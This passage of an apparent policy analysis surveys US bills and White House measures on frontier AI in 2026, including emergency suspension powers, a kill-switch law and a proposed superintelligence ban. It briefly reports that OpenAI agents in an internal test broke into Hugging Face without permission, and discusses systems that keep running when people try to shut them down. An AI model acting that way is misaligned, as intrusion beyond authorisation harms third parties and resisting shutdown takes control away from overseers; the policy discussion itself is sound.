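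### Restraining developers

The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in June 2026. It would make frontier developers report incidents, let in independent auditors and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent danger of catastrophe.

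Such an order would let the government control what happens to a model without acquiring it, and Crowell & Moring explain that it could cover development and internal use as well as release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test inside OpenAI. The secretary would have had the power to stop similar tests while they were still private, provided that the government learned of them in time and considered the danger catastrophic.

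The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but the partnership behind it was under strain. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a stricter version, with more incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. States could keep laws at least as protective as the federal one, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

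The White House has also taken up the dispute over state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force does not acquire AI models for the government.

Other members have chosen narrower tools:

- Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Trahan has a similar one.
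- Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposes that NIST write security standards for organisations that use AI agents.
- Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposes that NIST lead the testing of AI models.
- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act. Companies would have to be able to shut down their AI systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after certain catastrophes.

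Lieu's plan would be hard to reconcile with a national push for open-weight models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Congress could exempt open models, but that would leave out the systems that are hardest to recall. It could instead let developers publish only models below some level of ability, which seems more sensible if officials can measure dangerous abilities well.

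### Forbidding superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers in September 2026, with Khanna as a co-sponsor. The bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, not by how it compares with humans. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. These criteria are easier to test than the Commission's standard, which is whether a machine surpasses the best human at every task.

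But they could also cover much weaker systems. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face without permission, and AI coding tools speed up research somewhat. The ban could apply to products already on sale if one such ability were enough. If a system needed all of them, the ban would cover far fewer models, and a company might avoid it by making its model always obey a shutdown command.

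This bill would probably make a national programme to build AGI impossible, at least until the new agency was working. People who expect China to race would object that an American ban does not bind Beijing, an objection Hendrycks and his co-authors also made to a voluntary moratorium. Sanders's supporters can reply that a machine nobody can shut down endangers Americans whoever builds it. That reply supports a ban on releasing such a machine better than it supports a pause on all advanced AI, because a pause would also stop work on systems that people can control.

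Khanna plans a separate Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models that can improve themselves until the government has put safeguards in place. Employees who deployed an unauthorised system or disabled its safeguards could face criminal penalties. Khanna also supports American open models. He could consistently do both by encouraging only open models that cannot improve themselves, but he would need a dependable way to identify them.

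The table shows the status of the main measures in early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends will lapse, including Sanders's tax on AI shares.

| Measure | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Study | Law since December 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Test systems and study options, including nationalisation | Introduced, not law |
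| National open-weight initiative | Help American developers | A recommendation by two House committees |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Change permits and protect electricity customers | The Senate had voted to advance it by mid-November |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Restrict China's access to chips | Negotiators had agreed to add them to the defence act |
| FRONTIER Act | Restrain developers | Introduced in the House; one author is rewriting it |
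| AI Kill Switch Act | Restrain developers | Lieu plans to push for it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbid | Introduced in both chambers |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Forbid until safeguards exist | Khanna plans to introduce it |

### What the White House has set up

The White House prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice President JD Vance praised that approach on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That day Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models.

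The accord's signers agreed to some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it planned to detect models that entered computer systems in unexpected ways. Each would have minimum internal standards by 31 January. The companies said only that they would "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by that date.

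These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't give officials power to punish one that hasn't or to stop a dangerous test. The companies hire the auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. The accord gives the state no company shares, model weights or special right to use a model.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside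 the government.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. If the count began with the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Under its reported charter, the force is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Recommending such a requirement would be a departure from the administration's preference for voluntary promises, and the requirement would resemble part of the FRONTIER Act.

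The force can do little more than advise and coordinate. It is looking for ways to use agencies' existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The White House has published few details about it and announced no funding to build or buy models. Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

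Clayton's view is close to the Commission's. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, as Financial Express reported. But his job gives him no way to make the government first unless he persuades Trump to ask Congress for a programme.

The administration has done more to acquire AI through ordinary purchasing. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers would make it easier to replace one that objected to a military use, as Anthropic did. But the government would not get the models' weights unless the contracts required suppliers to hand them over.

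### The November 2026 elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. A national AGI programme would need land and power lines, as commercial data centres do, so it might meet the same opposition.

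The new Democratic majority can pass bills in the House by itself, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. A bill requiring security breaches to be reported might attract that many, especially if Clayton's force recommends one, but Sanders's ban almost certainly would not.

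Democratic leaders' clearest promise has been to hold investigations, which don't need the president's consent. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said Democrats would investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership. Other Democrats and outside groups want hearings on how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, according to Lau and colleagues.

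Democrats disagree about who should write AI laws. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, while Chris Van Hollen of Maryland proposed a panel of both chambers. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can help write bills but has no formal power to pass them.

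Some newly elected Democrats want to go further than their leaders. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, would ban superintelligence, forbid AI systems from designing more capable ones and create an independent safety agency. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, called for a pause in AI development. Scott Wiener, who wrote several AI laws in California, wants federal safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers. These are campaign promises and policy outlines, and none of the three could introduce a bill in Congress before taking office in January.

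Neither Crowell & Moring nor Lau and colleagues list a state AGI programme among the new majority's plans. The idea's one connection to the majority's leadership is that Schumer appointed Michael Kuiken, who first proposed it, to the Commission.
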